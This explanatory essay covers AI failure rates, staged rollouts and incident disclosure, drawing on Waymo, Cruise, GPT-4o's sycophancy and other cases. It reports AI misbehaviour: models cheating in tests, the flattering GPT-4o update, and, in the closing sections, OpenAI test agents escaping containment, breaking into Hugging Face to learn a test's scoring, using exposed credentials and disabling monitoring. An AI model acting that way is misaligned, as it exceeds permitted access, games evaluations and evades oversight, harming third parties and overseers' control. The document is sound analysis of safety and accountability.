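The newest models broke the fewest rules in the airline test. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe violations were rare. But the test had only 26 tasks after faulty ones were removed, and each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. By the rule of three, an agent with no severe violations in those 130 attempts could still commit one in up to 2.3 per cent of attempts. The real uncertainty is greater because repeated attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. The language model that judged the violations may also have missed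 some.

The acceptable failure rate depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works alone. Review also makes failures less severe, since the only harm from a mistake that someone catches is usually the time spent correcting it.

Comparing agents only by how often they fail leaves out how severe the failures are. For example, if one model cheats in 0.8 per cent of test runs and another in 8 per cent, those rates don't show which model's cheating is more severe.

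A gap that large is evidence of how readily each model breaks rules, but it doesn't rank the models by the harm they would do. Peeking at an answer key and breaking into another company's computers would each count as one run with cheating. If the first model did $1,000 of damage each time it cheated and the second did $50, the first would do twice as much damage overall despite cheating a tenth as often. All these figures are invented, and the model that cheats less may well be safer, but showing that would require a record of what each model did when it cheated.

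Severity can also change while the rate stays the same. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has warned that more capable models could cheat in ways that do more harm and are harder to detect. Missed cases would also affect the measured rate. AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases.

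### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and then release it to answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to show up in such tests.

A pass-or-fail test records a safe answer as a pass, even if the same prompt would produce a dangerous answer one time in a thousand. Jones and colleagues measured that probability for each prompt. The risk of releasing the model then depends on all the probabilities together:

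chance of at least one dangerous answer = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million prompts has a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set by first turning each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p does. They then fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test to show how the top score grows with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extended that line to the larger set.

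The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a range of test sizes, the method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look ready for release when it isn't.

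For comparison, by the rule of three, 900 safe answers would rule out only failure rates above 1 in 300. The forecasts can estimate rarer failures because they use the near misses and assume that the pattern among the riskiest prompts continues beyond the test. Like the starting belief about a driverless car, that assumption replaces a great deal of testing and needs its own evidence.

The evidence so far covers sets of prompts up to 1,000 times as large as the test, all written in the same way. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users find new uses for a model or when attackers adapt to its defences. An error of a factor of ten in the forecast also matters a lot when failures are expensive. If the company forecast one severe failure per million invoices for System B, the true loss could be anywhere from $1 to $100 a task. The forecasts cover only how often failures happen,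 so someone still has to estimate how much harm each one would do.

### Counting a failure twice

A severe failure is both evidence about the system, which changes the estimated failure rate through the odds calculation described earlier, and a harm that someone suffered. Both matter in an assessment, but they are relevant to different questions, and adding them together counts the failure twice.

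B cost $10.01 a task in the trial, as the first table shows. The company's forecast for next year, which took account of similar systems, was also $10.01, by coincidence. The $10 million failure had already raised that forecast from $5.01, so an assessor who added another $10 a task "because of the disaster" would count the failure twice and arrive at about $20. The lost money is a good reason to demand compensation from B's developer, but not to expect twice as many disasters next year.

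Caution can have the same effect without anyone noticing. Suppose one analyst replaces the best estimate of B's severe failure rate, 1 per million, with the top of the plausible range, 5.6 per million. A colleague then counts each disaster three times because the company could not easily survive one. Both choices are defensible, but together they raise B's expected loss from $10 to $168 a task, and a manager who sees only the final figure can't tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from caution.

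If news of the failure would drive away customers, the company should count that loss once, in addition to the missing $10 million. The simplest safeguard is to write down the estimated failure rate, the cost of each failure and any extra weight separately, with the reason for each, before multiplying them.

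## Staged rollout

If testing can't rule out rare, severe failures, a developer can still limit how many people are exposed to them at first. In a staged rollout, the developer releases a system to larger groups or for riskier uses in steps, and decides at each step whether to continue. The maker of a file-handling agent might start with 100 volunteers and let the agent read files but not change them. The maker could then add users, allow edits and eventually allow deletion.

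A developer planning such a rollout has to decide who gets access and for which uses, what to measure, and which results should lead it to expand, pause or withdraw. If it decides what counts as good enough only after seeing the results, it can justify almost any expansion.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) describes how the company enters a new area. People first drive the cars manually, then the software drives with a trained operator on board who can take over, and finally the cars run without a driver. By September 2020, the software had driven more than 20 million miles, but only 74,000 of them without an operator. Waymo makes a separate decision for each combination of software, vehicle, use and driving conditions. It requires that the cars not create "any unreasonable risks to safety", a standard that leaves a lot to the judgment of its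 own staff.

### The argument from asymmetry

The claim that trust is easier to lose than to gain seems to support starting small:

1. A failure costs more trust than a success earns.
2. A failure in a small stage harms fewer people and attracts less publicity than the same failure after a full release.
3. It therefore costs less trust.
4. Small stages reveal failures in time for the developer to correct them.
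5. A developer that wants to keep people's trust should therefore begin small.

The first premise is true of some hazards and doubtful for others, but the argument hardly depends on it. Even if a failure reduced trust only as much as a success raised it, a developer should want fewer people to lose their files. The size of the asymmetry matters more in deciding how much delay is worthwhile. A developer concerned only with trust should give up at most three successes to avoid a failure that cancels three, but a much slower rollout makes sense if one failure cancels 4,650, as in the earlier example of the sound and unsound agents.

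A small stage limits harm more reliably than it limits publicity. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. Yet the widely circulated Highway Patrol video showed one car on one freeway, with an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). A striking failure can make the news even when the stage is small, and a new kind of service may attract more attention than a familiar one.

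### Failures that small stages miss

The fourth premise depends on how often the failure happens. The table shows the chances for a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses, in a four-stage rollout, again assuming that one use doesn't affect the next.

| Uses in the stage | Chance of at least one failure in the stage | Chance that the first failure comes in this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
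| 10,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 33% |

The failure has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in the first two stages and a one in three chance of first appearing in the last stage, which would produce about ten failures on average.

Stages can still reduce harm. A developer that withdraws the system at the end of the stage in which the first failure occurs should expect 4.3 failures in all, compared with 11.1 if it never withdraws it. If it could withdraw the system as soon as the first failure happened, there would be only one, however large the stage. Small stages limit harm mainly because developers take time to notice a failure and respond. If that takes three days, the developer should expect 0.3 further failures at 10,000 uses a day and 300 at 10 million.

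Developers have to test deliberately for rare failures to find them before a large release. Suppose an AI agent sometimes deletes the wrong files, but only when a folder contains links to files elsewhere. If one task in 10,000 involves such a folder, and the agent fails on a tenth of those tasks, it fails once in 100,000 tasks overall. Thirty tests on such folders would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing the fault. It would take about 300,000 ordinary tasks to have the same chance.

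Deliberate testing is better than a small rollout stage at finding rare failures, but only those that testers can imagine. Ordinary users in a small stage are good at revealing common problems that the developer never imagined. Both methods will probably miss a failure that is rare and that nobody imagined.

### Starting with low stakes

Economists have a separate argument for starting small, based on the risk that a partner might cheat. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Joel Watson modelled a long partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy. The partners jointly decide how much is at stake over time, and each chooses whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the most efficient equilibria, meaning the best outcomes that the partners' uncertainty and incentives allow, the stakes generally start low and grow, and partners' behavior quickly reveals whether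 they are trustworthy. Two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

Pessimism needn't prevent cooperation if the first stake is small. Suppose, as a simplified example, that only one partner in 100 is trustworthy. A trustworthy partner would eventually be worth $1,000, while the rest steal whatever is at stake in the first round. Starting with $100 gives an expected gain of $10 and an expected loss of $99, so it isn't worth trying. Starting with $1 gives the same expected gain but an expected loss of only 99 cents.

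A more patient cheat would behave well in the first round and wait for a larger sum, so the stakes can't rise too fast. Whether the partners can change the plan later also matters. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, found that a strong condition on renegotiation selects a single equilibrium, in which the partners also start small. The types separate more slowly there than in the efficient equilibria of the later paper. This gives some theoretical support to committing to a schedule in advance, although a company relaxing its own release rules isn't quite like two partners renegotiating.

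Watson's results concern partners who choose whether to betray each other. Faulty software makes no such choice, so the model fits the developer better than the software. A company could take great care while it has 1,000 customers and a regulator is watching, then become less careful once it has millions. The model would also fit an AI system that behaved well only while little was at stake. The results don't show that failures reduce trust more than successes increase it, or that users will trust a system more if it starts small.

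Trade is a closer comparison because the doubt there is often about ability. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models firms that place a trial order or run a pilot project to find out whether a supplier in a developing country can handle a large project. It links the decision to start small to the risk and to the cost of searching for a partner. A pilot is informative only if it resembles the large project. A supplier that delivers 100 shirts on time may be unable to deliver 100,000. Similarly, an agent that summarizes files safely may still be dangerous when it deletes them.

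Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, tested how much smaller the first stage should be. Pairs of strangers played two rounds of a game in which each could keep some tokens or give the other player three times as many. The stakes totalled 10 tokens, which either the players or a computer split between the two rounds. Pairs earned most when about 60 per cent of the stakes were in the second round. Players who set the stakes themselves moved towards that split with experience, and they earned more from it than pairs whose stakes the computer chose.

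Making the first round even smaller didn't help. In the best division, the second round was only one and a half times as large as the first. According to the theory behind the experiment, when little is at stake in the first round, selfish players lose little by cooperating to win the other player's trust for the second. Cooperation in the first round then reveals less about a player, and betrayal in the second pays more. Small sums of money between strangers are a poor guide to the right size for an AI rollout, but there too a first stage can be so safe that doing well in it is weak evidence about the next.

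### Whether to release early

The main argument for early release is that developers can't anticipate how people will use a system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) argues that the company's tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it spot problems and learn what matters to users. For example, people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI had seen less of this only a year earlier and had not made it a priority.

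Delay can also do harm. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so a delay in expansion leads to about three more such crashes for every million miles that people drive instead. Early release may also give society time to adapt, for example by letting schools rewrite their exams before students have much better tools. This benefit is harder to test, because people may adapt to the first version in ways that don't suit the next one.

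The argument against staged rollout is that people who first use a weak system may continue to distrust it after it improves. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. In the first, 98 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, with a true ratio of 51 to 49. An automated system recommended an answer before each image appeared. Participants did 300 trials in six blocks. For 53 of them, the system was right 50 per cent of the time in the first block and improved by 10 percentage points per block until it was perfect. For the other 45, it started out perfect and declined to 50 per cent. Participants rated their trust in the system from 0 to 100 every ten trials.

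Trust in the declining system was high at first and fell after a delay. But trust in the improving system fell too, and didn't rise even when every recommendation was correct. In the second experiment, 49 new people used a system that was 70 per cent accurate at first and perfect from the fourth block onwards. Their trust rose over the first four blocks, then levelled off.

Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is difficult to recover after people have used an unreliable system, and that people should start using a system only when it is reliable enough. They suggest aiming for about 70 per cent reliability, a figure from earlier research on when automation becomes useful, but add that the right level depends on the application. For example, 70 per cent would be too low for an agent whose failures destroy its user's files.

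The result is weaker evidence against early release than it seems. A system that is right half the time when there are two possible answers does no better than chance, and few developers would release one. Nobody told the participants whether their answers or the recommendations were correct, so those with the improving system had little chance to notice the improvement. In the picture-memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants did learn the right answer after each trial, and their trust rose when the program was accurate enough.

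The two starting levels are also hard to compare. Participants who began at 70 per cent trusted the system less in the first block than those who began at 50 per cent, although its advice was better. The two groups came from separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways. Still, boredom is an unlikely explanation for the changes in trust, because both groups did the same number of trials and trust rose in one but fell in the other.

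The first group's accuracy improved as the system improved, which suggests that participants relied on its advice while trusting it less. A developer that looked only at usage would have missed the loss of trust.

The two sides disagree less if the first users are few. A developer can learn from 1,000 volunteers who know that the system is unfinished, and even if their trust stays low, millions of other people won't have formed an opinion yet. But volunteers tend to be more enthusiastic and expert than the public, so they may miss problems that matter to everyone else. And if they post their worst experiences online, those posts may determine what the public thinks of the system.

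### GPT-2 and the flattering chatbot

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages by model size. It published only a small version in February because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Anyone could copy the published files, so OpenAI could delay each release but couldn't undo it. Even if few people misused the model, that wouldn't show whether the delay had prevented harm, because the full model may not have been very useful for producing deceptive text. The release also wasn't a test of whether people trust a cautious developer more.

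ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own computers, so the company can withdraw a version within a day. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it gave all users an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version was too agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

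OpenAI had first given the update to a small number of users and measured their ratings, preferences and usage. Those results and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and launched the update.

A bigger trial would probably not have helped, because the failure was common and OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. People often like flattery, and the update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it had learned to do well on one of the measures OpenAI used to judge it. OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not check for flattery. But the company's published guidelines for the model had a whole section against flattery, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025).

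The case is a warning against using trust to decide when to expand a rollout. Users in the trial may well have trusted the new version more than the old one, although it deserved less trust. A developer that aims for calibrated trust needs to measure answer quality separately. OpenAI's account has no measurements of trust before and after the withdrawal, so it doesn't show how much trust the company lost.

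OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers look good. It also planned to add a trial stage for volunteers in some cases. It concluded that no launch is small. That is true of a product with 500 million users, but it also suggests that the first stage of the rollout had achieved little. The update went out to everyone over two days, which left almost no time between stages to notice what the trial had missed.

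### Waymo's freeways and floods

Waymo adds cities and kinds of road separately, so it can suspend one part of its service and keep the rest running. In 2026 it repeatedly had to suspend service on freeways. Its account of the spring incidents is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator.

| Date in 2026 | Cars entering closed freeway work zones | What followed |
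|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, then recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software |
| 5 November | Three cars near Burlingame, California | The state barred driverless freeway operation on 11 November |

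Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, so the November incidents came after two rounds of corrections. The corrections may still have helped. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after the update.

The dates also show a problem with the earlier calculation of detection probabilities, which assumed that failures are independent. Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same confusing closure. A thousand cars passing one set of cones are therefore closer to one test than to a thousand, so a stage needs varied conditions as well as many miles.

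For example, some faults appear only in certain weather. On 20 April, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but still drove into it. The company excluded more roads and weather conditions from its service the same day, then recalled 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). On 18 November, several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The recall was about faster roads, so this may have been a different fault. San Francisco has almost no rain in summer, so no number of journeys there between June and September would have revealed it.

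Waymo temporarily paused its service in the city. Five days later it stopped rides throughout the Bay Area before more storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Stopping on a forecast means the company doesn't wait for a failure, but it works only for dangers the company already recognises and can predict.

The freeway halts also provide some evidence about who should be able to stop a rollout. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving a day after its cars entered the work zone. In November, it paused six days after the first incident, on the same day as the state's order. Waymo may have been investigating during those six days, and it went further than the order required by also stopping passenger rides on freeways in other states. ABC News reported that it kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which was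 a return to an earlier stage of the rollout. Still, after two corrections had not prevented further incidents, Waymo could no longer decide on its own to resume freeway rides in California.

None of this shows what happened to public trust. The students in Slovic's study thought that a quick response to signs of trouble would greatly raise their trust in a nuclear plant, so Waymo's pauses may have reassured some people. Others may have learned from the pauses that the cars can't handle roadworks or rain. A survey would have to separate the effect of the incident from the effect of the response.

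### Restricting a dangerous model

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by limiting who could use it and for what. In April 2026, the company wrote in the model's system card, a public report on its abilities and risks, that it had decided against general release because of a large increase in capabilities. Instead, a limited group of partners used the model to defend software against attack. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the danger as the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in existing code.

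In June, Anthropic released two further models. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public with extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not design to be safe for general use, went first to selected partners, according to *Behold Mythos!* (2026).

The first stage gave defenders time to repair their software before similar abilities became widely available. Measuring how often a system fails is a different task and requires different users. The defenders could show Anthropic what the model was able to do, but not how often the public would try to misuse it, because Anthropic had chosen people who were unlikely to attack anyone. Evidence about Fable 5's safeguards had to come from people trying to get round them.

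The case doesn't show that restricting access increases trust either. Some people will think the company is giving up sales for safety, but others will see an advertisement, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also implies that it is powerful.

Anthropic limited access to the model because of its hacking ability. According to *Overview*, a set of notes on the system card, the company's published policy for managing dangerous capabilities did not require this. Published rules are best treated as a minimum, because a developer may encounter a danger they don't cover.

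### Deciding when to stop

A developer should write its stopping rules before a rollout begins, because early success makes stopping harder and pressure to launch makes it easy to discount bad news. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering model, but no rule let those doubts block the release when ratings were good. Publishing the rules makes it harder to change them quietly. It may also increase trust, as good policies did in White and Eiser's studies, if people believe the developer will follow the rules.

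The rule involves a trade-off. Suppose a developer would accept one severe failure in a million uses but not one in 100,000, and the next stage lasts a million uses. The table shows how often two possible rules would stop a system with each failure rate.

| Rule | Stops a system that fails once in 1,000,000 uses | Stops a system that fails once in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first failure | 63% | Over 99.99% |
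| Stop at the fourth failure | 2% | 99% |

The second rule separates the systems much better, but it takes effect only after four severe failures. That may be acceptable if the failure is a wrongly booked hotel room. If the failure is a death, the developer should pause and investigate after the first one, even though the system may turn out to be acceptable. The pause is less damaging if people already expect it from the published rule.

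The severity of a failure should also determine the size of the next stage. After 30,000 uses without a severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, by the rule of three. If the next stage has 100,000 uses, the developer should allow for about ten failures. If each failure deletes files worth $50,000, users would lose $500,000. Backups that cut the loss to $5,000 per failure would reduce the total to $50,000. A developer that wants to limit the plausible loss to $50,000 can therefore expand to 100,000 uses with backups but only to 10,000 without them.

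Giving an outside body the power to halt a rollout is reasonable, but there is less evidence for it, mainly that Slovic's students approved of a citizens' board that could close the plant. In Waymo's case, the Department of Motor Vehicles acted after similar incidents had already led to "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). An outside body doesn't lose revenue when it stops a service, but it also has less reason to care about the benefits that people lose. The department wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has given no timetable for its decision, according to Potter. With a numerical standard, Waymo would know what to demonstrate, and the public could check whether the department was being too strict or too lenient.

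An outside body also has to find out about failures before it can act on them. Other drivers can see three robotaxis in a construction zone, but when an agent deletes someone's files, often only the user and perhaps the developer know.

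## Disclosing incidents

When an agent deletes someone's files, its developer can often decide whether anyone else hears about it. Telling the public will almost certainly reduce trust. Keeping quiet may avoid that loss, but if the failure comes out anyway, people learn about both the failure and the concealment.

### The chance of being found out

Let D be what the developer loses by disclosing a failure, C what it loses if it conceals the failure and someone finds out, and q the chance that someone does. The expected cost of concealment is qC, so disclosure is cheaper when

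q > D ÷ C

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost $10 million in lost business and an exposed cover-up would cost $50 million. Disclosure then costs less on average if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. That threshold rises to 67 per cent if an exposed cover-up would cost only $15 million, and falls to 5 per cent if it would cost $200 million.

The asymmetry principle matters less here than one might expect. If people gave all bad news twice as much weight, D and C would both double and the threshold would stay the same. The decision depends on how much worse people think a cover-up is than the failure itself. The students Slovic surveyed judged a cover-up far more harshly than a contained accident.

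Companies may also underestimate the chance of discovery. If 20 employees know about a failure and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that it comes out is 18 per cent. With 100 employees, it is 63 per cent. The risk also rises with the number of failures a company hides. If it hides ten, each with a 5 per cent chance of discovery, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one comes out, and investigators will then look for the rest.

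Some failures are still very unlikely to be discovered. If only one user lost files and the chance of discovery is 2 per cent, the developer in the example can expect to lose $1 million by keeping quiet and $10 million by disclosing. But this calculation counts only the developer's losses. If a warning would prompt other users to make backups and save them $20 million, disclosure is worthwhile overall, even if nobody would otherwise have discovered the failure.

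That is an argument for a legal duty to disclose, but a small fine would do little to encourage disclosure. California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) caps fines at $1 million per violation. Adding that to the cost of an exposed cover-up lowers the chance of discovery above which disclosure is cheaper from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. For a failure with a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $150 million to make disclosure cheaper. It is probably easier to raise the chance of discovery, by protecting whistleblowers or giving outsiders access to a company's logs.

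### Open and concealed errors

*Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) reports two experiments on how much concealment adds to the damage. It uses four categories from research on how people detect faint signals. A manager who thinks there is a danger may be right (a hit) or wrong (a false alarm), and one who thinks there is none may be right (an all-clear) or wrong (a miss).

Eiser and White describe one such experiment in their 2006 review. They asked 64 participants how each of eight events at a nuclear plant would change their trust in the managers. Each category of event had an open and a concealed version. In the open false alarm, managers shut down the plant and warned local residents because of a warning system that turned out to be faulty. In the concealed one, they evacuated staff over a suspected fire but never told the residents.

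| Events | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Open | +0.22 |
| Concealed | −0.80 |
| Cautious decisions (hits and false alarms) | +0.37 |
| Risky decisions (all-clears and misses) | about −0.95 |
| Correct decisions (hits and all-clears) | −0.19 |
| Incorrect decisions (misses and false alarms) | −0.39 |

The review gives −1.96 for risky decisions, which must be a mistake. Each pair of rows splits the same eight events in half, so every pair should have the same average. Open and concealed events together average −0.29, as do correct and incorrect ones, so the figure for risky decisions has to be about −0.95.

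Whether the managers were right made no significant difference to trust. An open false alarm raised trust more than an open hit did. The concealed miss reduced trust by far the most. Trust fell much less after the open miss, even though the managers in that story admitted to ignoring signs of corrosion before a toxic leak.

People may see a false alarm as evidence that managers put safety before output. If so, a developer that withdraws an update over a suspected fault, and says why, could gain trust even if the update turns out to be harmless. But the participants read about only one open false alarm. A developer that raised one every week would probably lose people's confidence in its judgment, and users might start to ignore its warnings.

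The participants also knew about every concealed event, so the experiment helps compare an exposed cover-up with an open admission but can't show how often cover-ups succeed. The comparison is inexact because a suspected fire and a faulty warning system are different events, and the participants were again predicting their own reactions.

### Being first with the bad news

Public relations researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation announces its own bad news before anyone else does. Trial lawyers sometimes use the same tactic, revealing a weakness in their own case before the other side can. *An experimental study into the effects of self disclosure* found that when a brand had behaved immorally, consumers trusted it more if it disclosed the incident itself than if a third party did. When the brand's product had caused harm, it made no difference to trust who disclosed it.

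Most AI failures resemble harmful products more than immoral conduct, so developers may gain little trust just by being the first to disclose them. But a failure disclosed by someone else differs from a cover-up, because the company may not have known about the fault. If it knew about a dangerous fault and hid it, the problem is also a moral one.

The tactic's success also depends on how suspicious people are. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that it worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. If confessions become a standard part of public relations, readers may learn to discount them. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* compared six pairs of crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that the tactic's effect may also vary between cultures, though six pairs are too few to establish why.

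Openness may help more if it starts before anything goes wrong. In a study of student nurses, Conchie and Burns found that open communication about occupational risks raised trust less than a lack of communication lowered it. Later bad news about risks reduced trust among nurses who already had little of it, while good news raised trust only among those who already had a lot. If a company starts communicating only after a scandal, its good news may therefore have little effect.

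### Less use but more trust

Being open about a product's drawbacks can make people trust the source more but use the product less. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen et al., 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants who read clear information about a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

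The fall in acceptance is harmful when a health authority has a good vaccine, but a fall in the use of an AI product may be what calibrated trust requires. If an agent sometimes deletes the wrong files, people without backups should stop giving it permission to delete anything. A developer that judges its disclosure only by usage will conclude that the disclosure failed, even though users may have more confidence in the company and a better idea of what its product can do.

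### Cruise's missing 20 feet

Cruise disclosed its October 2023 crash but left out the worst part, that its robotaxi had stopped and then dragged a woman 20 feet. According to the findings published in January 2024 by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, Cruise employees met officials the day after the crash and tried to show them the full video. Poor internet connections may have kept the officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

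The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead the officials in those meetings. Managers had been preoccupied with correcting the false impression that their car had caused the crash. But the regulators also needed to know about the dragging, because that was the part Cruise's software was responsible for. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

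Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to federal regulators. That omission was harder to excuse, and it led to the criminal charge and the $500,000 fine. The regulators imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty. Both amounts were small compared with the loss of Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver in California.

Discovery was almost certain in this case, because regulators could ask for the footage and so many employees knew what was on it. Admitting the crash harmed Cruise, and leaving out the dragging harmed it again when the omission was exposed. It is less clear how much the omission contributed to Cruise's later collapse. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

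### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
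| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage caused by agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken into its systems |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish full reports |

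OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection, but this was not a hard test of its honesty. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already made the attack public, and Hugging Face staff were reconstructing it, so OpenAI's role was likely to be discovered anyway. The signs in May are a better test because only OpenAI knew about them, and the public didn't learn of them until August. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the signs were significant. In September, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to another incident in May, involving a German website, that the company had not disclosed.

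The first statement was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said the models had been looking for the answers to a test. It did not say when the attack began or how long the company took to notice it. Three days later, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), people in the industry were pressing for more information, and OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 28 July it added that the models had also used exposed login details to enter a few accounts on other services.

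In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, not the one or two previously assumed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, since they had already found a way to produce the answers.

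As these corrections show, a company that discloses an incident early will get some of it wrong. But if it waits until it understands the incident, other people remain exposed. A short notice followed by a fuller report is a reasonable compromise, provided the notice states what the company doesn't yet know. Otherwise people may take each correction as a sign that the company was hiding something.

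### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that, apart from removals noted in the text, it had taken out nothing important to the conclusions.

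METR's investigation covered the agents rather than OpenAI, and it left out the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry and OpenAI's planned fixes. METR could therefore explain a good deal about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it could not say whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them sooner. Readers need to know that to decide how far to trust OpenAI.

In its 37-page report, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But it left out the exact instructions that researchers had given the agents, so outsiders can't tell how far those instructions encouraged the agents to keep going regardless of the consequences.

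METR acknowledged that it wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this had influenced judgment calls in drafting and editing its report, though it stood by the conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would not have this conflict, because they would not depend on invitations.

### Honest companies can look worse

Disclosure brought OpenAI a lot of official attention. Iowa and 14 other states asked the company to stop the tests until it could show it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena.

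California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state wants a court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major AI laboratory had found.

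The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also used OpenAI's own publications against it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Other developers could conclude that anything they publish may be cited in a lawsuit.

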